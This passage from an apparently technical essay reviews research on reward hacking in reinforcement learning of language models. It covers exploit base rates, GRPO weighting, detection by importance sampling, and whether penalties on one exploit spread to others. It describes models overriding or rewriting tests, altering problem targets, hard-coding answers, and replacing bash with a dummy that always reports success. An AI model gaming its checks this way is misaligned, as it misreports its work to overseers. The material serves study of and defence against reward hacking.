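At a rate of 0.09 per cent, that many rollouts would contain about 46 overrides even if training never made them more common. One would appear every four or five steps on average, and there would be a 90 per cent chance of at least one in the first ten steps. Some of these would be failed attempts, so successful exploits were rarer, but the model probably sampled one long before step 80. Most of the delay seems to have been the time training took to amplify the exploit after it first appeared.

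How fast that happens depends on what else succeeds. GRPO, the training algorithm here, compares each answer with the others to the same prompt and divides the difference by their standard deviation. If k of the 16 answers succeed, each success gets a weight of

√((16 − k)/k)

An exploit gets an advantage of 3.9 when the other 15 attempts fail, but only 1 when it is one of eight successes among the 16. Training therefore pushes hardest toward the exploit on problems that the model can't solve honestly.

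This fits what Wong and colleagues found when they varied the difficulty of the problems, with ten runs of 400 steps on each set. On the standard set, where the model started with about 20 per cent correct, exploits came to outnumber correct answers in all ten runs. On an easier set, where it started at 49 per cent, this happened in only six runs, and about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the easier runs to 800 steps changed little. If the exploit's base rate on the easier problems was anywhere near 0.09 per cent, each of the four remaining runs sampled the exploit many times without it becoming more common than correct answers.

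### What brings an exploit within reach

Overriding run_tests() takes one short function definition, and the function's name is in the prompt, but many exploits take more steps. If each step of an exploit has a one in ten chance of following the step before, a three-step exploit has a base rate of one in a thousand and would appear about 51 times in 51,200 rollouts. A six-step exploit has a base rate of one in a million. This calculation underestimates how often long exploits appear if the first step makes the rest likely, as it may when a model writes out a plan and then follows it.

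Sampling settings can turn a small probability into zero. Wong and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens even less likely, and with a top-p of 0.95. At each step, top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to cover 95 per cent of the probability and discards the rest. An exploit that needs a discarded token can't occur until training makes that token more likely for some other reason.

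Partial credit can make a rare exploit easier to learn. If the six-step exploit earned a little reward at each step, training could reinforce the first step, which would appear in a tenth of all rollouts, and build up the sequence from there. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be on legitimate tasks. It uses a programming language invented for the study and based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, a version of Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle, and training with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress. Training with a reward for the fraction of tests passed made some progress but stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. After a switch to the all-or-nothing reward, complete solutions stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, or some 346,000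 rollouts at 768 per step, and then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Anyone who had stopped in the middle of that flat stretch would have concluded that training couldn't solve these puzzles.

An exploit can earn partial credit that the designers didn't intend. In the experiment with run_tests(), an answer that solves the problem and also overrides the tests gets full reward, so training can reinforce the override before the model relies on it. When Wong and colleagues gave honest near misses partial credit by rewarding the fraction of tests passed, the first exploit appeared no later than before, and about as many runs ended in exploitation.

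Easier tasks can have the same effect as partial credit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a search problem on which a model earned no reward until the training data included easier versions. Its proposed explanation is that the easier versions teach skills, such as following a branch to its end and backtracking, and that the model then searches among skills instead of single tokens. A listed exploit could be the easier version of a substitute. A model that has learned to edit test files has already practised finding the tests and working out what they check, which a more elaborate exploit may also require.

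As training proceeds, the policy usually becomes less varied, and new exploits become harder to find. Peng and colleagues put this in a formula. If K rollouts reach the same point and choose among options with probabilities p_v, the average number of different options they try is

Σ_v (1 − (1 − p_v)^K)

An option with a probability of 1 per cent has a 15 per cent chance of appearing among 16 rollouts. If training lowers that probability to 0.01 per cent, the chance falls to 0.16 per cent. As the leading option approaches certainty, the sum approaches one for any fixed K, so extra rollouts late in training add little exploration. In the December 2025 experiment, 93 per cent of the final model's answers overrode the tests, leaving 7 per cent for all other approaches.

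This narrowing gives less protection against close variants. Wong and colleagues saw the model replace the tests with a function that did nothing, a few hard-coded answers, tests that matched its own wrong output, or code that printed results without checking them. If they had penalized only the function that did nothing, training would already have been sampling several substitutes.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

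Researchers disagree about whether the same limit applies to honest problem-solving. Reinforcement learning may find solutions that the base model couldn't, or it may only make the base model's existing solutions more frequent. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the base model matches the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts, training has probably improved reliability and little else.

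The sceptical case goes back to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. According to Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the study found that base models solve more problems than their trained versions when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem. On two maths benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts, at most 1 per cent of problems were solvable only after training. Yang compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they were trained from, and counted a problem as beyond the starting model if that model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores on any of four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed this for just 3.5 per cent of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter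 model's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the clearest evidence on the other side in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol. Because answer length was limited, the model could not solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts, having learned to merge several rules into a single valid step.

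The model had trained only on problems from the three easier levels, so it never sampled a solution to the hardest ones during training. Rewards for solving the easier problems had still made solutions to the hardest ones likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The model correctly applied a shortcut in seven of nine test circuits, although no demonstration had included that shortcut and no training problem had required it.

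Some less controlled results also support this side. *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications for programs, reports that with 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16, though 16 attempts is a weak test of what the base model can do.

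The two sides may be describing different conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds gains at pass@128 only when pretraining has covered the task thinly and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Standard maths benchmarks don't meet the first condition because pretraining covers them too well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also finds that the answer depends on the training pipeline. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training learns nothing from problems the model never solves, and proposes training on an ordered series of tasks as the remedy.

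None of this refutes the claim that a reward has to be collected before it can reinforce anything, but the objection also depends on behaviour with a negligible base rate staying negligible. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that it sometimes doesn't. If learning a related behaviour raises an exploit's frequency from one in a million rollouts to one in a thousand halfway through a run of 51,200, the second half will contain about 26 instances.

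The evidence from maths probably also understates how easily training finds exploits. The December 2025 run spread its 51,200 rollouts over 992 problems, about 52 each. A correct solution to one problem is mostly useless for the next, so a rare solution has about 52 chances to appear. Overriding run_tests() works on every problem, so it has 51,200 chances, and each success makes the override more likely on all the other problems.

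### Estimating the probability of an unseen exploit

If designers could measure an exploit's base rate before the exploit ever appeared, they could compare it with the planned number of rollouts and know roughly how safe they were. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to do this with importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on exploits, writes the first few words of a chain of reasoning, and the original model continues from there. The estimate is the average, over many attempts, of

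E × p(opening) / q(opening)

where E is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 if it doesn't, p is the opening's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the copy. If the copy writes an opening once in a hundred times and the original would write it once in a million, an exploit that follows counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using coding problems whose checkers had deliberate flaws. They fine-tuned the model on some types of exploit and tracked how often it used other types. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was 3 in a billion, but direct sampling gave 2.9 in 10,000, about 100,000 times higher. A run of 51,200 rollouts would be expected to contain about 15 exploits at the measured rate and practically none at the estimated rate. The estimates came close to the truth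 only after exploits had become common enough to count directly.

The failure arose because the copy's openings steer the model toward deliberate cheating, but most of the early exploits looked accidental. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the exploits for words such as "exploit" and "bypass", and found none in 62.5 per cent of exploits at checkpoint 15, compared with about 17 per cent at checkpoint 44. A model can stumble on an exploit by writing bad code that happens to pass, so it can be far less likely to think of cheating than to be rewarded for it.

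The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the estimates' slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10 per cent. The slope ranked all six cases that did above all ten that didn't. Openings written by Claude, a model from a different family, did little better than chance.

This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledge. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test mostly checked whether the slope differed between two kinds of training data. The training was also supervised fine-tuning on written examples rather than reinforcement learning, so the model didn't have to discover anything through reward. And the copy needs examples of the exploit in question, but designers won't have examples of a substitute nobody has thought of. A rising estimate might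 be a good reason to look more closely at a run, but a low estimate isn't evidence that the run is safe.

### What one clean run rules out

Suppose a search of the logs from a run of 51,200 rollouts finds no instance of some exploit. If the exploit's rate had been above about one in 17,000 throughout, the run would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of containing an instance. (For zero instances in N rollouts, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/N.) So the search is fair evidence that the rate was lower than that. It can hardly distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero, although at one in a million a run 100 times as large would contain about five instances.

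The limit also assumes that the search would recognize the exploit. It applies to whether the exploit appeared, but people often report only that it didn't take over, and whether it takes over depends more on luck. The ten runs that Wong and colleagues did on easier problems used the same model, problems and reward, and differed only in their random seeds, which mainly set the order of the data. Someone who had done only one of these runs would have had a 40 per cent chance of concluding that the setup was safe. With three runs, the chance of seeing no takeover would have been about 6 per cent. Doubling the length of the runs barely helped, so on this task more seeds would have been a better use of the same computing power.

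A clean result may also not carry over to another model or task. *Investigating reward hacking*, an earlier EleutherAI report, describes many attempts to make Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learn exploits through reinforcement learning. The models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. But the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to override run_tests() within about 100 steps, so the earlier results did not show that this family of models resists reward hacking. EleutherAI also fine-tuned larger models on examples of exploits and tested them on new types without asking them to cheat. GPT-OSS-20b exploited the flaw in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 per cent. Developers who scale up a clean run usually change the model as well as the number of rollouts, and the old model's 3/N limit then no longer applies.

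## What pretraining makes probable

If an agent picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 150,000, it would produce a given five-token exploit about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Qwen3-4B's base rate for overriding run_tests(), or trying to, was about nine in ten thousand. The difference comes from pretraining. The model had already learned from code how to define a function and what a test suite is for, so it didn't have to learn either during reinforcement learning.

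But pretraining also teaches honest work. The same model started out solving the standard problems about 200 times as often as it overrode the tests. A patch can therefore fail if pretraining has made a substitute for the blocked behaviour likely enough for the policy to try, but it can succeed if pretraining has made honest work the most common behaviour that still earns reward.

### Two models out of eight

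*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a small environment for studying where cheating comes from. The model gets a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and must combine them arithmetically to reach a target, such as 57. The file solution.py contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and test.py contains the function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can cheat by changing the problem or by rewriting the check. Training rewards any answer that passes the test, and the researchers separately check whether it solves the original problem.

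They ran reinforcement learning on eight open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. Each run sampled at least 120,000 rollouts, more than twice as many as in the experiment with run_tests(), and either way of cheating takes a line or two of code in a file that the prompt displays. Having an easy exploit in plain view was evidently not enough. (The six models may never have sampled a cheat, or they may have sampled some while honest success grew faster.)

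Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that hadn't cheated, fine-tuned them, and ran reinforcement learning on them. For the fine-tuning data, they started with 16,000 worked answers written by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is a common way to filter such data. About 1.2 per cent of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find a solution. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning the rate for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80 and 90 per cent. This rise was due to the cheating examples rather than to fine-tuning as such. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of the problems honestly.

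The effect of so few examples isn't very surprising. A model that copied the 1.2 per cent rate would produce about 120 cheats in ten thousand rollouts, which is plenty for training to amplify. The examples also came from problems that o4-mini had failed to solve. If the fine-tuned model cheats in the same circumstances, its cheats will often be the only successful answers to their prompts, and GRPO gives a lone success the most weight.

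Reinforcement learning still had to amplify the habit, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) finds a similar effect in much larger models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced by reinforcement learning, cheats substantially more than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. Not every model responded to the examples. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. With a smaller set of 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80 per cent whether 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the examples were cheats, though it got there faster with more cheats.

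Qwen2.5-3B is an exception. It reached about 60 per cent cheating with no fine-tuning, but about 19 per cent after fine-tuning on the set with 5 per cent cheats. The comparison is rough because the training setups may have differed in other ways. But 95 per cent of the fine-tuning examples showed honest solutions, so fine-tuning may well have strengthened honest work more than it strengthened cheating.

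### The form of the exploit

Khalifa and colleagues broke down two models' cheats by type, and the two models cheated in almost entirely different ways. Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned from o4-mini's examples, rewrote the check in test.py in at least 99.9 per cent of its cheats. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned from reward alone, never edited test.py and changed the target every time. In one answer it failed to reach 57, suggested that the problem might contain an error, and set the target to 175 because it had an expression equal to 175.

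Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to do so. That is plausible, because o4-mini had also altered the verification code. But the two models differ in size as well as in fine-tuning, so the examples may not account for the whole difference.

If this reading is right, the prior narrows the search, though not completely. When the researchers sampled from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 1, it cheated in 85 per cent of attempts, and 0.04 per cent of those cheats changed the target. That is about one attempt in 2,900, though the estimate probably rests on very few cases. If designers made test.py read-only, a run of 51,200 rollouts would contain about 17 such cheats even before training amplified them, so training could find this substitute. But honest solutions would probably be far more common, and would gain most of the freed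 probability wherever the model could solve the problem. This fits the finding that honest performance recovered when Khalifa and colleagues penalized cheating.

### Knowing an exploit and using it

A model can have the ability to cheat and still almost never use it. EleutherAI tested for both ability and use with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Some are trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the checker computes the expected outputs from the same inputs that it passes to the submitted code, so the code can change the inputs to ones with known answers. Each problem statement includes a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

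Reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models made little progress toward these exploits. In one run, EleutherAI's measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent cheats were honest but buggy programs that passed inadequate tests. EleutherAI then fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35 per cent of them. So the gap between their unprompted rates (about 25 per cent against under 5) reflects their readiness to use a new exploit more than their ability to find one. The unprompted rate matters more for reinforcement learning because training prompts don't normally ask for exploits.

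Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, also separated knowledge from use. They trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described three exploits. The models learned what the exploits were but mostly became no more likely to use them. In reinforcement learning with no mention of the exploits in the prompt, two Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their runs, and two GPT-OSS models did so in neither. The Olmo models needed extra exploration to learn this, so the researchers sampled more answers per prompt and let each update raise the probability of unlikely tokens further. In a separate experiment, where the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most of the settings the researchers tried.

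GPT-OSS can learn to cheat from reward. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and another large open model, Kimi K2.5, on a more varied set of programming environments, using a curriculum to encourage exploration. Both models easily found their first exploits without any implanted knowledge of them.

### Exploits left out of training

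Each of EleutherAI's checkers is vulnerable to only one type of exploit, so every exploit the model has practised fails on a problem with a held-out type. This resembles the situation after a patch, when the designers have blocked the exploits they know about but another still works.

In EleutherAI's later experiment, fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20b on one group of exploits raised its success rate with a separate group from 0.03 per cent to 61 per cent. Simpler exploits mostly appeared first. Four of the more complicated types never occurred in about 4,000 attempts at each of the first three checkpoints measured, but by the end the model used them in 44 per cent of attempts.

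A real substitute may be harder to reach than the held-out exploits. The hints pointed to those exploits, and the model learned from written examples of many types, whereas a policy that discovers one exploit through reward practises only that one. In the earlier experiment, fine-tuning mostly made models better at using exploits they could already find when asked. One exception was mock functionality replacement, an exploit that GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen 3 32B found only after fine-tuning.

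Yudelson and Ivanov provide evidence from reinforcement learning. In one held-out environment, a model could speed up a parallel computation by acquiring more processors than it was supposed to have. The trained model cheated increasingly often in this environment as training on other tasks went on, mainly with a trick the researchers hadn't expected. It did long calculations in advance and reused the results during the timed part. Elsewhere it missed exploits much like those it had practised, and it often stopped after trying its first idea. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a toolkit of strategies and a slight preference for using them, rather than a general drive to find whatever earns reward. GPT-OSS-120b most often overwrote the tests or printed the expected answers, whereas Kimi K2.5 most often hard-coded the answers.

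The toolkit included at least one remote exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov built an environment with varied tests so that no single trick would work on all of them, and many of the tests couldn't be overwritten. GPT-OSS-120b learned to replace bash, the program that runs the commands, with a dummy that always reports success. This is much like overwriting the program that reports the results, which the imagined agent with the test suite did once in a million attempts. The trick didn't become the model's main exploit, though they suspect it might have with longer training.

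Cheating in the number game also carried over to ordinary programming. Khalifa and colleagues gave their models problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with up to three of the tests visible, and used another language model to find solutions that copied answers from those tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated this way rose from 3 per cent to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4 per cent to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder LeetCode problems, the trained Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 14 per cent of its passing solutions and the trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in 10 per cent.

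Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had generalized a disposition to exploit rewards, because they had trained on altering the number game but then hard-coded answers. However, the monitor counted only hard-coding, so it would have missed any solution that overrode the tests. Training on number puzzles might also have made the models worse at programming, which would raise the share of passing solutions that cheated even if cheating became no more common. But honest passes would have had to fall about twentyfold to explain the whole rise for Qwen2.5-7B, so cheating probably did become more common. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a similar pattern across four purpose-built games, in which learning one exploit generally helped models use or discover others.

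### Behaviours linked only by a description

All of these exploits involve tampering with code or tests, so a model might generalize from one to another because they look alike. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested behaviours that don't look alike. They first trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings and supply the reward in some kinds of training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

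They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, first with written examples and then with reinforcement learning. They held out the other five, which include avoiding any mention of climate change and adding a colour word to answers in Spanish. The table gives the average rate at which the model showed each behaviour when it had the opportunity.

| Stage of training | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
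|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After written examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The documents had described all 52 biases, including the held-out ones, so the model did not have to guess them. The only link between putting chocolate in a recipe and avoiding climate change is that, in the documents, reward models score both highly. When Marks and colleagues left out the documents but kept the rest of the training, use of the held-out biases rose only from 17 per cent to 20, so most of the generalization depended on the documents.

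This matters for patches because exploits also appear together in ordinary pretraining data. A page about how programs cheat on tests may mention hard-coded answers, early exits and altered test files, and a model that learns one of these from reward may become more likely to try the others. A substitute for the listed exploit can therefore become probable because many writers have put the two in the same category.

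Marks and colleagues note that they didn't remove answers that used held-out biases during reinforcement learning, so an answer that used a held-out bias alongside a trained one could earn reward for the trained one. This leaves the mechanism uncertain, because the held-out bias might have spread through this correlation, as traits do in the account by Soubki and colleagues. Marks and colleagues think such a correlation would most likely arise because the model had already linked the behaviours. The reward could still only reinforce biases that the model showed. When they skipped the written examples, their usual version of the model showed the biases too rarely for reinforcement learning to explore them well, so they switched to a version that showed them more often.

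In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and the same documents. Preference training, which makes a high-reward answer more likely relative to a low-reward one, increased the held-out behaviours as well as the trained ones. Fine-tuning on the high-reward answers alone made the held-out behaviours less common than they had been after training on the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that some of these answers didn't use a held-out bias where they could have, and that the model learned to do the same. They also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the documents about them. The feature also responds to chemistry and technology, so it isn't specific to pleasing reward models, but it suggests that these behaviours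 partly share a mechanism.

### Narrowing and spreading

There is good evidence from outside the study of cheating that reinforcement learning narrows a model to one of the forms it learned in pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on mixtures of maths datasets, each with a recognizable answer style. Reinforcement learning usually made one style dominant and nearly eliminated the rest within one pass over the training problems.

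The style that took over wasn't always the most common at the start, or the most accurate. One model initially wrote 62 per cent of its answers in the style of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28 per cent in the style of another, TinyGSM, but it ended up using TinyGSM's almost exclusively. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM's style was again more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's style took over and the final accuracy was lower. Starting rates and rewards are therefore not enough to predict which behaviour takes over. How quickly the network improves at each one probably matters too.

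Something similar holds for cheating. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 training runs on programming problems and recorded when at least half of the rollouts first contained a cheat. Models that cheated more before training didn't always reach that point sooner. The learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and the order of the problems also mattered, and ordering the problems from easy to hard made cheating worse. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the typical onset in a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of about 11 per cent. Predictions based on five real runs of the larger model had an error of about 24 per cent when tested on another five.

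Learning one exploit can make related exploits more likely while the model still cheats mostly in one way. The evidence for these two effects comes from different situations. Khalifa and colleagues counted Qwen2.5-7B's cheats by type in an environment where its most common exploit still worked, whereas EleutherAI tested held-out exploits on problems where the practised ones failed. The imagined agent from earlier shows how both effects can occur together. Its editing of test files rises from 1 per cent of attempts to 90, and its editing of a helper file, the substitute exploit, rises from 0.01 per cent to 1. The helper file accounts for about 1 per cent of its cheating at both times, so a count of cheats by type would suggest a fixed habit. But the substitute has become 100 times more likely, and honest success has fallen from 30 per cent to 4.5 over the same period.

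Spreading is therefore the better-supported account of what happens after a patch, at least for exploits the model already has some tendency to use. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), for instance, blocking two of three families of exploit during training concentrated the cheating on the third. Narrowing affects which substitute the model reaches first, favouring close variants of the exploit it has practised.

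A substitute doesn't have to appear whole in the pretraining data. In the string-rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues, reinforcement learning built new strategies from single steps and short chains of steps learned in pretraining. This worked reliably only when pretraining had favoured steps that shorten the string at the points where those steps were useful. A model that had seen a similar share of shortening steps, but not arranged in this way, did no better than one whose pretraining hadn't emphasised them. A model may likewise be able to find an exploit that no document describes if it has learned to carry out the exploit's parts in a useful order.

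For most of the models in these experiments, pretraining made honest work more likely than any exploit, and simple exploits more likely than complicated ones. This gives some protection against substitute exploits, but it depends on the model being able to do the task. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent cheating after they moved to harder programming problems and kept only those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5 per cent of the time. Sonnet 4.5 is a much stronger model than most of those they trained.

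## Whether the penalty spreads to similar behaviour

A model that learns one exploit often becomes more likely to use others, because pretraining and shared weights link them. These links could also mean that penalizing one exploit makes the others less likely. For example, a penalty for editing the test files might also reduce edits to the helper file, which nobody thought to penalize. This is probably the best reason to hope that the nearest unblocked strategy argument fails for neural networks even when a substitute is available.

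### Learning the rule behind the patches

In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot in a hurry knocks over a white vase. Its designers add a patch against breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one, so they go on to add patches for other kinds of vase. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that the robot should treat the patches as examples and learn what they have in common, which is presumably that it shouldn't break vases. Some generalisation is unavoidable, since even the first patch has to cover white vases in any place and any light. In the ambitious version, a system infers from patches against vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings that it shouldn't imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether any set of patches could achieve this, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

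A commenter called tristanm gave a reason to expect neural networks to extend a penalty to similar behaviour by default. Networks usually do well on new examples even when they have enough weights to memorize their training examples. On tristanm's account, a function with special exceptions is more complex, so gradient descent has to move the weights further to reach it and finds a smoother function first. A rule against breaking vases would then be easier to learn than a rule against breaking white vases. And if the function from actions to rewards is smooth, it will also assign a low reward to an action that closely resembles a penalized one.

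Another commenter replied that this works only when the unwanted rule is the more complex one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be the unwanted one, that reward comes from the button. Similarly, an agent penalised for editing test files could learn "don't edit the test files" or "don't cheat", which are about equally simple and both fit every penalty it has received. Armstrong later commented that the post was old and no longer really reflected Armstrong's views.

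Arbital's entry gives a more general reason for doubt, arguing that a set of human-labelled examples is unlikely to pin down a category with as many dimensions as "poisonous". The set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary, but people expect a system to learn it from a few examples because they have a single word for it.

This objection is weaker against a pretrained language model than against a system that must learn the category from the examples alone. The model was trained on a lot of text about cheating, so a few penalties may only need to select a category it already has. But they could also select a narrower one, such as tampering with test files. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty missing from the vase example. The only information Armstrong's robot has about blue vases is what it can infer from the patches, whereas a policy in training that breaks a blue vase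 is also rewarded for finishing the job quickly.

### How reward for the substitute opposes the penalty

Suppose the policy samples a behaviour y and the update moves the weights by ηΨ∇log π(y), where η is the step size. For a small step, the effect on another behaviour x is

change in log π(x) ≈ ηΨ · k(x, y), with k(x, y) = ∇log π(x) · ∇log π(y)

The quantity k compares the direction that makes x more likely with the direction that makes y more likely. If they point roughly the same way, k is positive, and a penalty on y (a negative Ψ) also lowers x. For a table of separate options, k is Σp² − p_x − p_y, summing over all the options, which gives the earlier condition for an unpenalized option to gain from a penalty. In a network, k also depends on how much the two behaviours rely on the same internal features. Ren similarly separates these influences into the strength of the update, the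 similarity of the two examples and a normalizing factor.

The patched agent shows how this spreading effect competes with reward. Let L be the listed exploit, editing the test files, and let V be the variant, editing the helper file. Give them a similarity s, where 0 means that they share no features and 1 means that the network doesn't distinguish them, and assume that neither shares anything with honest work. The push on the variant's logit is then

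p_V (r_V − r̄) + s · p_L (r_L − r̄)

The first term, which comes from the variant's own reward, is 0.00945 when the patch is applied. The second, which comes from the penalty on the listed exploit, is −0.0495s. The variant's logit therefore falls at first if s is above about 0.19, and rises if s is lower.

The balance changes as training continues, because a policy that has stopped editing the test files gets no more penalties that could spread to the variant. Suppose the policy now uses the listed exploit in one attempt in a thousand, the variant is still at 1 per cent, and s is 0.5. If the average reward is 0.5 because honest work often fails, the reward pushes the variant up by 0.005 and the penalty pushes it down by 0.00025, so the reward is 20 times stronger. If honest work has become so reliable that the average reward is 0.99, the reward's push is only 0.0001 and the penalty's is about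 0.0005, so the penalty is about five times stronger.

The outcome also depends on how rare the variant has become by then. In this simple model, if penalties lower the listed exploit's logit by 5, they lower the variant's by 5s. That divides the variant's odds relative to honest success by about 12 if s is 0.5, and by about 90 if s is 0.9. A short run might then never sample the variant, in which case the variant's reward would have no effect.

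If the policy does sample the variant, each reward undoes some of the penalty's generalization. The reward makes both exploits more likely through the features they share, and the next penalty makes both less likely again, so these effects largely cancel. The updates tied to what distinguishes the two exploits, here the file name, build up, and the policy gradually learns exactly which exploit is penalized. Rewards for jobs that broke blue vases would likewise teach the robot that only white ones matter. The smoothness that tristanm described helps little at that point, because a network will learn a sharp boundary if its training data keep requiring one.

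### Penalties that cover every exploit

A penalty experiment directly tests the nearest unblocked strategy argument only if some unpenalized exploit still earns reward during training. In the number game of Khalifa and colleagues, no exploit earned the full reward. They started with the Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned from o4-mini's examples and reduced the reward for every answer that passed its own test without solving the original problem. An honest solution earned 1, a cheat earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 depending on the run, and a failure earned 0.

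All three penalties brought cheating below 20 per cent, and the larger ones reduced it more. Even under the largest penalty, cheating earned more reward than failing honestly, so the model could still gain by cheating on problems it couldn't solve. But it could learn to solve most of the problems, and solving those honestly earned more reward than cheating.

The penalties also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems that were not part of the training. With the largest penalty, 15 per cent of passing solutions on HumanEval cheated, compared with 38 per cent without a penalty. On the LeetCode problems, the rate fell from 14 per cent to 3 per cent. Cheating on these problems meant copying answers from the visible tests, which the penalty didn't cover, so this is good evidence that the effect of a penalty can spread from one kind of cheating to another. The model's rate on HumanEval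 was 3 per cent before training, so the penalties seem to have prevented most of an increase rather than made the model more honest than it was originally. The number game also never rewarded copying test answers, so no reward worked against the spread.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that suppression spread across less similar domains. A detector that learned to recognize exploits in one domain from a reward model's internal representations helped suppress exploits in others. Exploitation also spread, as a policy trained to exploit coding tasks became more sycophantic although it got no direct reward for sycophancy.

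Wong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the penalty. In *Steering RL Training*, the December 2025 version of their study, they used the real tests to label every answer accurately. They then compared penalizing the exploits with what they call screening, which discards the exploits so that they don't influence the update. A successful exploit earned no reward under either method. The penalty kept exploitation near 0 per cent, the same as before training. With screening, exploitation reached 0.9 per cent, and attempts to override the tests persisted and grew.

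Attempts could grow because the labels counted an override as an exploit only if the answer failed the real tests, so overrides in correct solutions still earned reward. Screening did not counteract this. The penalty discouraged overrides in incorrect solutions, which share most of their features with overrides in correct ones, and its effect apparently outweighed the reward. This partly tests the argument, because a behaviour close to the listed exploit did earn reward. But the reward was for solving the problem, and a correct solution would have earned as much without the override.

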